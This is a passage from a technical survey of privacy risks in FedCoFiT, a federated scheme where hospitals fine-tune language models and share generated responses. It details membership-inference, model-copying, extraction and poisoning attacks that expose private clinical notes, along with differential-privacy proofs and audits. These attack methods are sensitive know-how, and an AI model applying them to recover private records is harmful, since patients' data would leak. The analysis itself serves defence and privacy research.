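Secure aggregation can't hide this, because a sum of texts has no meaning and the server has to embed each response separately. In this respect, FedCoFiT exposes a client more than adapter sharing with secure aggregation does, even though its messages are thousands of times smaller. But the server receives no weights or gradients, so it can't run attacks such as ProjRes. It also can't ask a client's model its own questions as long as everyone keeps to the agreed prompts. A dishonest server that wrote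 the prompt list could include the opening words of a note it suspected a hospital of holding, so the hospitals have a reason to check the list before answering.

The other hospitals see fewer responses, but they see them unaltered. If all ten hospitals win equally often, about 50 of each hospital's 500 responses go to the other nine in every round. A hospital can rule itself out as the source of a response and may recognise another hospital's abbreviations or house style.

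The grouping step removes responses with an unusual meaning, but it can leave private details in place. Suppose A's model had memorised a patient's name and added it to the pneumonia summary. The summary would still mean much the same as B's and C's, so the server might well choose it. Every hospital would then receive the name and train its own model to repeat it.

In FedCoFiT, each hospital keeps its own final model instead of producing a shared one. A hospital that uses its model only internally reveals nothing further to outsiders. If it publishes the adapter, anyone can study weights that were trained without noise on private notes. Sending only text during training does not protect those weights.

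## What labels, probabilities and generated text reveal without noise

A client that keeps its weights to itself still sends outputs that its model computed after training on private data. How much an output can carry depends on its form:

| Message | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One hard label, ten classes | 3.3 bits |
| Ten class probabilities, four bytes each | 320 bits |
| A 128-token response in GPT-2's vocabulary | about 2,000 bits |
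| GPT-2's probabilities for a single next token | 1.6 million bits |

A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so it fits easily into a response but not into a label. These capacities are upper limits on what an output can reveal about a private record. Most of what a model outputs depends on the prompt and general knowledge, and very little on any one record.

Labels also hide small changes. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on chest X-rays, and adding one patient's X-ray raises the predicted probability of pneumonia for a public image from 0.81 to 0.84. The change is visible in the probabilities, but the label is "pneumonia" either way. The label would change only if adding the X-ray made a different class the most probable.

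Evidence that labels leak little is only weak evidence that generated text also leaks little. Like labels, generated text hides small changes in the model's probabilities, because it shows only the token chosen at each position. But labels come from a short list that everyone knows before training and that contains no patient names, while a language model can output a patient's name or copy a whole sentence from a note.

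### Labels, probabilities and weights compared

The best-known evidence on labels comes from FedCT, the label-sharing predecessor of FedCoFiT. Each client trains on its private examples and the public ones, using the latest majority vote as the label for each public example. At fixed intervals, the client relabels the public examples with its updated model and sends the new labels to the server, which takes another vote.

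Abourayya and colleagues tested FedCT with five clients on five image datasets, two of them medical. They assumed a semi-honest server and ran membership attacks on the clients' messages. The accuracies below are averages over the five datasets.

| What clients share | Method | Attack AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | FedCT | 0.51–0.53 | 79% |
| Hard labels, to train a separate model | PATE | 0.58–0.60 | 73% |
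| Probabilities | Distributed distillation | 0.59–0.63 | 74% |
| Weights with noise, stated ε = 0.1 | DP-FedAvg | 0.62–0.71 | 65% |
| Weights | FedAvg | 0.71–0.76 | 78% |

FedCT leaked least and was as accurate as sharing weights. Hard labels alone can't explain its low AUC, because PATE also uses them and its AUC was close to that of sharing probabilities. Perhaps repeated training towards a common vote makes the clients' models more alike and reduces the effect of individual records, but the experiments don't isolate this.

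In the DP-FedAvg row, the measured AUCs go up to 0.71, although no attack can exceed 0.525 at ε = 0.1. The stated ε must therefore cover a different unit of data or a different release from the one attacked. Perhaps it covers a single round, while the attacker saw many. With Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 500 rounds at ε = 0.1 each would allow an AUC of 0.70. Whatever the cause, this row cannot be used to compare FedCT with weight sharing that really has an ε of 0.1.

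Abourayya and colleagues warn that their measure can misjudge the risk for the most vulnerable records. An attacker with an AUC of 0.52 could still identify 4% of members with certainty, or 200 of a hospital's 5,000 notes.

The clients in this comparison also held similar data. When data is very uneven, some clients never see certain classes and can't predict them sensibly. A server could then infer from a hospital's labels which diseases the hospital rarely treats, and a membership attack would not measure this leak.

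FedCT's only test with a language model measured accuracy alone. Ten clients fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. FedCT reached 73% on the reviews and 65% on the tweets, compared with 59% and 61% for averaging weights. The clients shared labels, so the test doesn't show what generated text would leak.

### Copying a model from its probabilities

A server that collects enough of a client model's outputs can train a copy of the model on them. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, studied this for protocols in which clients send logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Their semi-honest server has only the public examples and the client's logits for them. It can't choose the examples and doesn't know the client's architecture or data.

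The server averages the client's logits over recent rounds, giving later rounds more weight, and trains its own model to reproduce the average. For rounds 3, 4 and 5, the weights are 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12. Early logits are less informative because they come from a half-trained model, but they add some variety. Wan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the server's copy on the client's private task, and found that the attack could succeed even with public data unrelated to the private data. It improved on earlier model-stealing methods by up to 4 percentage points.

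Copying a model is a different harm from membership inference. A copy can perform a hospital's task without containing anything about a particular patient, and in ordinary weight sharing the server has the model anyway. Wan and colleagues are concerned that an attacker could use the copy to help mount a membership attack. They didn't measure how well such an attack works, but later work on text did something very similar.

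### Attacks that need probabilities or weights

Fine-tuned language models can leak a great deal about their training data to anyone who sees their token probabilities. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with its public base model on a candidate text. Their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training changes little for tokens a model already predicts confidently, but when the model gets a token wrong, training raises the correct token's probability, often without making it the top choice.

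The attack adds up the increases in log-probability at these positions and divides the total by the sum of the decreases. If three such tokens changed by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.1, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on XSum, a collection of news articles. These are the shares of members that EZ-MIA detected at a 1% false-positive rate:

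| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The attack on the smallest model with LoRA barely beat guessing, which would detect 1% of members. But LoRA does not make fine-tuning private. The gap narrows as models grow and also depends on the data. On AG News, a set of short news items, the attack detected 46.7% of members for Llama-2 with LoRA.

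*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen attacks in which the attacker has more access. The attacker downloads a published adapter, knows its base model, and can compute anything from the two. After three passes over the training data, the best attack on Llama-2 had an AUC of 0.765 on AG News, 0.721 on chatbot conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. After ten passes, the best AUCs were close to 1.0. The AG News adapters had rank 4, so a low rank doesn't protect a published adapter, although it can hinder attacks on a single gradient.

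Comparing with the base model helped the attacker a lot. On the medical questions, it raised the AUC of one attack from 0.689 to 0.775. An attacker can usually make this comparison for a LoRA adapter, because the adapter is useless without its base model and publishers normally name that model.

Ran and colleagues also reduced the leak by putting adapters in fewer layers. In each block of the model, a feed-forward part widens the representation and then narrows it. With adapters only in the narrowing layers, the best AUC on AG News fell from 0.765 to 0.585, while perplexity rose only from 1.098 to 1.110. Very high dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, lowered the AUC by up to 0.154. Neither measure guarantees a limit on how well a better attack could do.

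EZ-MIA needs the probability of every token in a text the attacker chooses, and LoRA-Leak needs the adapter. Under response sharing, the server and the other clients get neither, unless a hospital publishes its adapter.

### Attacks that need only text

Someone who can sample from a model often enough can estimate its probabilities even when they are withheld. If 30 of 100 continuations of a prompt begin with the same word, that word's probability is about 0.3. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) built an attack that uses this idea and found that it consistently beat earlier text-only attacks.

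*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the attacker prompts the model with the opening of a candidate text and checks how much of the remaining wording appears in the continuations. The attack tended to improve with more samples. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports a text-only attack that rivals attacks using a model's internal probabilities.

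All three methods assume that the attacker can query the model freely. In response sharing, a server that follows the protocol gets one response per public prompt in each round. After three rounds it has three samples for each prompt, each from a different version of the model, and the prompts are unrelated to the targeted note.

Membership tests on synthetic text come closer to this situation. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on film reviews (SST-2) and on AG News, then used it to generate a synthetic dataset as large as the original. To test for leakage, they created texts called canaries. Each canary had a 50% chance of being added to the training data, and those added appeared 12 times. The attacker saw only the synthetic text and had to work out which canaries the model had been trained on.

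The most successful method counted word pairs. To estimate how likely one word is to follow another, the attacker adds one to the number of times the pair occurs, then divides by the sum of the first word's count and the vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary has 950 words and "lung" occurs 50 times in a hospital's generated text. If "abscess" follows it 9 times, the estimate is 10/1,000, or 1%. If it follows twice, the estimate is 0.3%. The attacker multiplies these estimates over a whole canary and compares the result with the results for models trained with and without that canary.

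These are the AUCs with access to the model's probabilities and with the synthetic text alone:

| Dataset | Canaries | Model's probabilities | Synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Real reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| SST-2 | Unusual generated text | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| AG News | Real articles | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| AG News | Unusual generated text | 0.996 | 0.654 |

Synthetic text leaks, but much less than the model does. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary must appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data for the text to expose it as much as the model does. Most patients in the running example have a single note, whereas even the real reviews in this experiment appeared 12 times each.

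In a follow-up analysis with 50-word canaries, runs of eight words from a canary hardly ever appeared in the synthetic text, whether or not the model had trained on that canary. On average, 29.6 of a canary's 49 word pairs appeared somewhere in the text if the model had trained on it, and 28.0 if it hadn't. Looking for synthetic texts that resembled a canary worked less well than counting pairs. A hospital that searched its responses for copied sentences would therefore miss most of what this attack uses.

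The records most at risk also depend on what attackers can see. If they can see the model's probabilities, the strangest texts are the easiest to detect, because the model has to memorise them. With synthetic text alone, the AUC fell towards 0.5 as canaries became very strange, because ordinary prompts did not lead the model to write anything like them, even though it had memorised them. On SST-2, the most exposed canaries began like a normal review and then turned odd, with an AUC of 0.760. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, runs its membership attacks on outlier records because they are plausibly more vulnerable. For generated text, such a test could miss the records that leak most.

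Many clinical notes open in the standard way and then describe something rare, which gives them the same structure as those canaries.

### Training an attack model on the text

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replaced the word-pair count with a language model. They planted 3,000 canaries ten times each in Enron's emails, fine-tuned Gemma3 12B on them with rank-64 LoRA, and used the resulting model to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned higher probabilities to the planted canaries than to similar texts they had left out. This method applies the copying attack of Wan and colleagues to text and adds the membership test.

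Training a model on the generated emails was a far stronger attack than counting word pairs. A canary can slightly shift the wording of thousands of generated emails without appearing in any of them, and training combines those shifts in one set of weights. Although the attacker had never seen the original model or the private emails, the attack model could complete some canaries. Given the first 50 tokens, it produced the next ten, exactly or nearly, more often for planted canaries than for those that weren't planted.

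Mitchell and colleagues still found that an attacker learns much more from the model than from its text. They conclude that restricting access to the model gives significant protection. They did not vary the amount of synthetic text, which matters for response sharing because a hospital sends only 1,500 responses over three rounds, compared with the 100,000 emails in their study.

However, FedCoFiT already includes the main step of this attack, because every hospital trains on the others' winning responses. This training is weaker than the attack, since the responses come from several hospitals and each hospital mixes in its own notes. But a curious hospital could still test candidate notes on its model, which is trained partly on the other hospitals' outputs, without sending any unusual messages.

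### Apparent leaks that are coincidences

Generated text is also easy to mistake for a leak, because a model that has learned what clinical notes look like will invent names, dates and phone numbers, some of which will belong to real people. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by randomly splitting a dataset in two, generating synthetic text from one half, and searching that text for rare details from both halves. They call a match with the unused half a phantom, because it cannot come from training on that person's record.

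In a financial dataset, 271 of 763 matches with personal details were false positives, so counting every match as a leak would overstate the leakage. The count needs a control group, which a hospital could create by withholding some of its notes from training.

Amin and colleagues search for personal details, copied passages and texts close in meaning to a rare record. Texts of the third kind are the hardest to spot by eye. A response could describe a patient's unusual illness in new words, and a filter that removes names and copied sentences would miss it. Invented details can also do harm, for example when a response attaches a made-up diagnosis to a real person's name.

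### When the server chooses the prompts

All of this changes if the server can write the prompts, because it can then use the free-query attacks.

Generated text can also let an attacker extract training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave GPT-Neo-1.3B the first 50 tokens of passages that each occurred only once in its training data, and generated 20 candidate continuations for each. With the best settings, the top-ranked candidate matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 50.7% of the passages.

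This result concerns pretraining, and the passages came from a benchmark made for extraction, so the figure of one half is not an estimate for ordinary clinical notes. The attacker also ranked the model's 20 attempts by token probabilities, which response sharing withholds. But more elaborate rankings made little difference, and ranking could help only if one of the attempts was correct. If a hospital's model reproduced a passage from a note when continuing it, the server would receive that passage in plain text.

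Hospitals can check the prompt list for openings of real notes, finalize the list before anyone trains, and refuse repeated prompts. A server is much more dangerous if it is allowed to change the list between rounds.

### Tampered models and poisoned training

A server could also supply a base model altered to memorise more. Ran and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, PreCurious, which makes membership inference easier if the victim fine-tunes the attacker's version of the model. Hospitals can avoid this by downloading the base model from its publisher.

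*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan et al., 2026) shows that one participant can increase memorisation of another's data during training. The attacker is one of ten clients that share weights, and the server is honest. The attacker knows the format of a record, such as the words before a social security number, but not the number. It trains its local model to assign low probability to many wrong numbers in that position. When an honest client then trains on the right number, that number stands out from the others, and the averaged model memorises it.

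In the experiments, the final model assigned a probability above one half to between 83% and 100% of 100 planted secrets, depending on the model, compared with at most 7% without the attack. The attack worked with LoRA and left scores on standard tests almost unchanged. However, the clients trained very heavily, making ten passes over their data in each of 80 rounds. If hospitals made a single pass per round, the model would have less opportunity to memorise their data.

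Al Mamun and colleagues' measurements don't support their claim that a variant of their attack evades differentially private training. They come from a separate test on GPT-2 without federation. With DP-SGD, the model never generated the secret. The variant instead compares the model's loss on each number in a list of candidates, and it ranked the right one first only when the noise was so low that the paper lists ε as infinite. At ε = 10, the right number scored below the average wrong one. Their complaint that privacy makes the model worse is better supported, since validation loss was 4.8 at ε = 10 and 0.7 with almost no noise.

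The main attack doesn't directly apply to response sharing, because a malicious client can't put its weights into anyone else's model. It can only send responses, and the server has to select them before other clients train on them. But Al Mamun and colleagues also tested a version that works only by adding examples to the victim's training data, in a setting with a single trainer. That version raised the probability of between 54% and 100% of the secrets above one half.

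In FedCoFiT, the server supplies such examples as prompts and consensus responses. A dishonest server could replace the real consensus with its own text, and a hospital that sees only the winning response can't tell whether any other hospital wrote it. The poisoned examples in the experiment began with token strings that the attacker had optimised, so a fixed list of readable prompts would block this particular version of the attack.

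## The guarantee that responses inherit from private training

A hospital can stop particular attacks by checking the prompt list and downloading the base model from its publisher. To limit every attack, including ones not yet invented, it has to add noise somewhere between its notes and its responses. In DP-FedCoFiT, the private variant of FedCoFiT, each hospital adds the noise during local training and then answers the public prompts as usual.

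### The theorem and its proof

Abourayya and colleagues prove that if a client's LoRA training in one round is (ε, δ)-DP, then the responses it sends in that round are (ε, δ)-DP as well. Over several rounds, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. The protected unit is one training example.

The proof follows one hospital's notes through the protocol:

1. The hospital trains its adapter with DP-SGD or another private method, so the adapter is (ε, δ)-DP by assumption.
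2. It runs the model on the public prompts. The responses depend only on the adapter, the prompts and the random choice of tokens. Generating them doesn't use the notes again, so by the post-processing rule they have the same ε and δ as the adapter.
3. The server embeds the responses, groups them and picks the winners. It works only from the responses, so this is post-processing too.
4. The winning responses influence the next round of training. Composition allows for this, because its rules still hold when each release depends on the earlier ones.

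The amount of text a hospital generates in step 2 does not affect its ε, whether it answers a single yes-or-no prompt or produces a million pages. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about synthetic data, which a privately trained model can generate without limit.

So this proof gives response sharing the same guarantee the hospital would have if it released the adapter itself. The responses may leak less in practice, but the proof doesn't give a tighter privacy bound for them.

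### Three rounds in the running example

In the earlier calculation, 100 steps of DP-SGD on a hospital's 5,000 notes gave ρ = 0.125, or an ε of about 2.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose the hospital does this in each of three rounds. Adding the budgets, as in the theorem, gives

ε = 3 × 2.52 ≈ 7.6 at δ = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Adding ρ first and converting the total at the same δ gives

ρ = 3 × 0.125 = 0.375,

ε = 0.375 + 2√(0.375 × 10.41) ≈ 4.3.

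The μ scale gives about 3.5. All three numbers are for the same training with the same noise. The best possible attack on a single note has an AUC of 0.73, up from 0.64 after one round.

To keep ε at 2.5 over all three rounds, a hospital needs a noise multiplier of about 35 if it adds ρ, but about 61 if it adds the budgets.

These figures apply if a hospital trains on its notes for a total of 100 steps per round, but FedCoFiT has two phases of training on the notes in each round. If each phase took 100 steps, the third set of responses would come after five phases, with ρ = 0.625 and ε = 5.7. Publishing the final adapter after the sixth phase would raise ε to 6.3.

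Training on the consensus responses adds nothing to these totals, because the responses come from outputs that already have a guarantee. The hospital therefore needs to clip gradients and add noise only when it trains on its own notes.

### Models carried from round to round

One step of the proof doesn't fit the algorithm as written. In the theorem, each round of training depends only on the hospital's notes and the transcript, which is everything the clients and server have exchanged so far. But in FedCoFiT, a hospital also starts each round from its own previous model, which depends on the notes and isn't in the transcript because the hospital never sent it to anyone.

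Suppose a hospital trains a model on its notes in the first round and skips training in the second. Its second-round responses still come from that model, so they can reveal as much about the notes as the first responses did. Accounting for the second round alone gives ε = 0, which would wrongly imply that the new responses reveal nothing about the notes.

Composing over the models instead of the responses fixes the problem. A round of DP-SGD has its stated guarantee for any fixed starting model, so composition covers the whole sequence of three models, and all the responses are post-processing of that sequence. The three-round totals stay the same, but the guarantee for a single round changes, because the third set of responses on its own has an ε of 4.3, not 2.5.

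A hospital could instead restart from the public base model in every round, and the theorem would then apply as written. The restarted model would keep only what the consensus responses carry over from earlier rounds, and it would have to relearn the rest from the hospital's notes.

### Prompts, tuning and the protected unit

The proof also requires that the prompts don't depend on the private notes. The server can still put the opening of a note in the prompt list if it learned that text elsewhere, because differential privacy holds whatever the attacker already knows. The condition fails if the hospitals build the list from their own notes, since the prompts then reveal private text before any model answers them.

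Abourayya and colleagues drew prompts from the fine-tuning datasets and kept them out of the training data. This protects the remaining examples but not the ones that became prompts. If ten hospitals picked 500 of their 50,000 notes at random and published them as prompts, each note would have a 1% chance of publication. A privacy analysis that includes this step must have a δ of at least 0.01, a thousand times the usual 10⁻⁵.

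Hospitals can still fit the prompts to their data, but doing so increases the privacy loss. In *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Gounley and Hanson, 2026), each client sends noisy counts of its texts by category, and the server generates synthetic text in those proportions. The same counts could guide the choice of prompts. If each note has one topic and each count has noise of standard deviation 10, ρ rises by 0.005 and the three-round ε rises from 4.33 to 4.36. The list of topics has to be public.

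Tuning on the hospital's notes can also reveal information about them, so it counts toward the privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that private training needs an extensive search for a good learning rate and clipping threshold. If a hospital tries ten thresholds in the first round and keeps the best adapter, a budget that covers all ten runs has ρ = 1.25, which raises ε from 2.5 to 8.8. This budget is pessimistic because the hospital releases only one of the ten results, but the hospital can't ignore the other nine runs. Tuning on public text avoids this added privacy loss.

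The number of rounds can also reveal something about a hospital's private notes. FedCoFiT's algorithm repeats "until convergence", and the decision to stop depends on the notes if the hospital judges convergence by its loss on them. Hospitals can avoid this by fixing the number of rounds in advance.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem's guarantee covers only a single note. For a patient with four notes, three rounds give ρ = 6 and an ε of about 22, and the best attack could reach an AUC of 0.99. Clipping each patient's total contribution, as described earlier, brings ε back to 4.3.

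It doesn't help with facts that appear in several people's records. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of relatives who each discuss one family member's illness. If a woman's Huntington's disease appears in her own record and in those of three children, the guarantee for that fact is the one for a group of four, where ε is again about 22.

### Why secure aggregation does not fit text

Secure aggregation reveals only a sum, which is enough for averaging adapters. FedCoFiT's server has to compare individual responses to find the largest group.

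Sending embeddings instead of sentences would not solve this. In the earlier five-hospital example, the three pneumonia summaries had an average direction of about 12°, but the sum of all five embeddings points to about 43°, between those summaries and the tuberculosis suggestion. That direction matches no response, and the server would have no sentence to send back.

Each hospital therefore has to add enough noise to protect its notes without help from the others. For the same guarantee per note, the three designs have very different amounts of noise in each number of the average gradient:

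| What the hospitals combine | Noise |
|---|---|
| Responses, each from one hospital's model | 0.004 C |
| Ten separately protected adapters, averaged | 0.0013 C |
| Gradients, securely summed at every step | 0.0004 C |

The last design needs 100 secure exchanges per round to get its tenfold advantage, which is a large overhead. But even plain averaging of noisy adapters cancels some of the noise, whereas choosing a consensus response doesn't, because the chosen text comes from a single noisy model. The grouping step can discard a garbled response only if enough of the other models still produce good ones.

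### Hiding the responses by other means

Trusted hardware, which Google already uses to train keyboard models, could do the comparison without showing the responses to the server's operator. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposes such hardware for federated systems in general. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Google runs in production to analyse text. A language model inside the hardware summarises each phone's upload separately, and only noisy totals leave the hardware.

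*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running generative models for several parties inside this kind of hardware, because standard cryptographic tools suit structured data but do not readily handle the meaning of text.

For FedCoFiT, the hospitals would encrypt their responses, and the grouping would run inside the hardware. The operator would see 500 winning responses per round instead of all 5,000. The hospitals still couldn't add less noise, because each winning response comes from a single hospital, whereas the hardware in Google's system adds noise to a total over many phones. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through the length of encrypted messages or through programs' timing and memory access patterns.

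Cryptography can hide individual texts if the protocol reduces clustering to counting and adding. Bao and colleagues do this with two servers that must not collude. Each user's device embeds one private text and finds which cell of a public grid the embedding falls into. The first server turns the cell into a random-looking tag without learning which cell it is, and the second counts the tags from a random sample of users. If a cell's count is high enough, its sampled users add a little noise to their embeddings and split them between the servers, which can recover only the noisy sum. A separate model then turns the average embedding back into text.

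The method needs many users. In the main experiments, with about a million texts per dataset, a cell needed between 30 and 60 sampled users to count as popular, so ten hospitals answering one prompt could not reach the threshold. The conversion also lowers the quality of the text. On Yelp reviews at ε = 4, the generated text had an average perplexity of 184 under GPT-2, compared with 27 for real reviews.

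### How well noisy models teach each other

DP-FedCoFiT is untested, so evidence on its usefulness has to come from other methods. *DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) compared private training with and without synthetic text. The aim was to produce a small private model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and the student was DistilGPT-2, with 82 million.

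In DistilDP, a 2024 method by Flemings and Annavaram, the teacher trains on the private data with DP-SGD and generates a large synthetic dataset. The student then trains on that dataset without further noise, because this only post-processes the output of a differentially private model. In DP-OPD, a frozen public teacher corrects the student's own continuations of private prompts, so the method needs no synthetic dataset and adds noise only to the student's training.

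These are the perplexities at a record-level ε of 2, where lower is better:

| Method | Model trained with noise | Yelp reviews | Patent abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, no teacher | Student | 48.12 | 41.80 |
| DPKD, private distillation without synthetic text | Both | 46.16 | 41.20 |
| DistilDP, synthetic text | Teacher | 44.15 | 32.43 |
| DP-OPD | Student | 41.68 | 30.63 |

Only the DistilDP row bears on response sharing. A student that learned from a privately trained model's text did better than a student trained with noise on the private data itself. Generated text can therefore pass on useful knowledge after private training without further privacy loss.

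DP-OPD's lead over synthetic text is less certain. Khadem and colleagues took the other methods' results from the DistilDP paper instead of rerunning them. They also tried five versions of their loss function on the patents and measured each on the test set. The best scored 30.63. The other four scored between 32.63 and 34.31, slightly worse than DistilDP. The stated ε covers one training run, so it doesn't include the privacy loss from choosing among the five.

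FedCoFiT's clients would have a harder task than DistilDP's student. That student learned from a much larger model, which had trained on all 1.9 million reviews or 200,000 abstracts, and it trained on the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text. A hospital would learn from 500 responses, without probabilities, written by models that were no larger than its own and had each trained on 5,000 notes. However, the theorem holds for any private method, so a hospital could use DP-OPD for its local training and get help from a large public model before it responds.

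The small size of each client's dataset may be the most serious obstacle. For generating synthetic text, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend private fine-tuning with more than 10,000 records and advise against it with fewer than 5,000. The experiments of Wang and colleagues show why. They fine-tuned a generator with DP-SGD at a record-level ε of 8, used it to write synthetic text, and trained classifiers on the result. Their clients shared weights, but in some runs only one client took part in the fine-tuning, which is close to a hospital training alone. A Yelp client held 15,000 reviews and a PubMed client held 2,250 abstracts. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy:

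| Task | No fine-tuning | One client, no DP | One client, ε = 8 | 40% of clients, no DP | 40% of clients, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, type of business | 70.4% | 73.7% | 68.2% | 74.7% | 72.6% |
| Yelp, star rating | 44.1% | 65.4% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| PubMed, about chemicals and drugs | 64.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 87.9% | 64.0% |
| PubMed, about health care | 53.6% | 70.0% | 59.1% | 75.0% | 63.8% |

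On two of the four tasks, private fine-tuning with a single client made the text less useful than no fine-tuning. Training with forty Yelp clients recovered most of the loss, partly because averaging their weights cancelled some of the noise. Training with eight PubMed clients still produced no gain on the drug task, where training without noise had added 23 points.

A hospital with 5,000 notes is between the two kinds of client in size, and the three-round ε of 4.3 is stricter than 8. Larger or newer models might be less affected by the noise. If they aren't, several of the ten hospitals could send responses no better than the public base model's, and the others would gain little from the consensus.

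## Whether hiding the weights makes the guarantee stronger

The responses of a privately trained model have an ε no larger than its adapter's, by the post-processing rule. Even if the hospital keeps the adapter to itself and sends only text, no proof can give a smaller ε for every model and every prompt list, because some models reveal as much in their answer to a single prompt as in their weights.

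### One answer can use up the whole bound

Suppose a training procedure checks whether a particular note is in the data and then stores a single word in the model. If the note is there, the word is "yes" with probability 88.1% and "no" with probability 11.9%. If the note is missing, the two probabilities swap. The model answers one public prompt with the stored word.

The ratio of 88.1 to 11.9 is about 7.39, or e², so with δ = 0, the smallest ε for which the procedure satisfies differential privacy is 2. Someone who sees only the one-word answer can test for the note exactly as well as someone who has the weights.

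Nobody trains a model this way, but DP-SGD can have a similar effect. Suppose the model in the running example has only one trainable number, w, and trains for 100 steps over all 5,000 notes, with a noise multiplier of 20 and C = 1. The target note raises w by 1 in every step, and the other notes don't move it. After 100 steps, w averages 100 with the note and 0 without it, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of √100 × 20 = 200.

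If the model answers "yes" whenever w is above 50, it does so in 60% of runs with the note and 40% of runs without it. If the note is equally likely to be present or absent, an attacker who sees only this answer can guess which with 60% accuracy, and an attacker who reads w directly can do no better. If other prompts had other thresholds, a few hundred answers would reveal w almost exactly.

In the worst case, a short message gives no protection, because one word can tell an attacker whether a record was in the training data. A proof that responses have a smaller ε would have to assume something about the model or the prompts that rules out such cases. The theorem for DP-FedCoFiT contains no such assumption.

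### Hiding the steps of training

Standard privacy accounting assumes that an observer sees every noisy gradient. A hospital that trains locally hides these gradients, and researchers have asked whether this alone lowers ε. In this setting, called the hidden-state setting, the observer sees only the final model. Any reduction in ε would apply equally to a hospital that sends its adapter after 100 local steps, so it would not favour sharing responses over sharing weights.

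Hiding the weights does strengthen the guarantee for some losses. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) reviews proofs for losses that are smooth and convex, which roughly means shaped like a single bowl. If the bowl is steep enough, each step pulls the models trained with and without a note closer together, and fresh noise masks the remaining difference. The privacy loss then levels off even if training continues, while the standard total keeps growing.

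LoRA training doesn't meet these conditions because its loss isn't convex. If B and A are single numbers and the ideal product is 1, the loss (BA − 1)² is zero at B = A = 1 and at B = A = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at B = A = 0. A convex loss can't rise between two minima. Freezing A removes this problem, but the nonlinear layers above the adapter still make the loss non-convex. An adapter with a frozen A in the model's last layer would come closest to being convex.

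Annamalai (2024) showed in *It's Our Loss* that hiding the intermediate weights does not strengthen the guarantee for every non-convex loss. The counterexample is a loss function that keeps a running total in the higher digits of a weight. At each step, it computes how strongly the weight's latest value suggests that the target record was in the training data, adds the result to the total, and clears the lower digits to make room for the next step's noise. A weight of 31.2, for example, could represent a total of 30 and a latest value of 1.2.

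With this loss, attacks on the final weight alone matched the theoretical ε at all four levels tested, from 1 to 10. The construction needed a dataset of ten billion records, nearly all of them zeros, because clipping limits each record to a tiny part of the rewriting. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses people use in practice can leak this much.

Steinke and colleagues propose an estimate for those ordinary losses. They assume that a note's gradient is the same in every step, as it would be if the loss were linear. The final model then contains that gradient once for every batch that included the note, plus all the noise. For T steps, a sampling rate q and a noise multiplier z, the attacker has to tell apart

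Binomial(T, q) + N(0, Tz²) with the note, and N(0, Tz²) without it.

The resulting ε is exact for linear losses and only an estimate for others. Steinke and colleagues built artificial cases that leak more than the estimate, but no attack they ran on realistic training exceeded it.

When every step uses all the notes, q is 1 and the binomial term is T. This is the one-number model above, with μ = 100/200 = 0.5. μ is the same for an observer who watches all 100 steps, so in the worst case the hospital in the running example gains no privacy by hiding the steps.

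Hiding the weights looks more promising when batches are small. For Gemma 2, fine-tuned in batches of 512, standard accounting gave ε = 26 and the estimate gave 6.0. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) also finds a possible gain when batches are small relative to the noise and no gain when they are large. Even with small batches, a record's privacy loss settles at a constant above zero, whereas with convex loss functions it can fade away as training continues.

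### Turning an attack into a lower bound

Since the proofs give no smaller ε, researchers measure leakage from below with an audit:

1. Choose a canary to plant.
2. Train many models, half of them with the canary and half without.
3. Attack each model and count how often the attack says "yes" in each half.
4. Convert the two rates into the smallest ε that could have produced them.

The last step rearranges the definition of differential privacy, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, into

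ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

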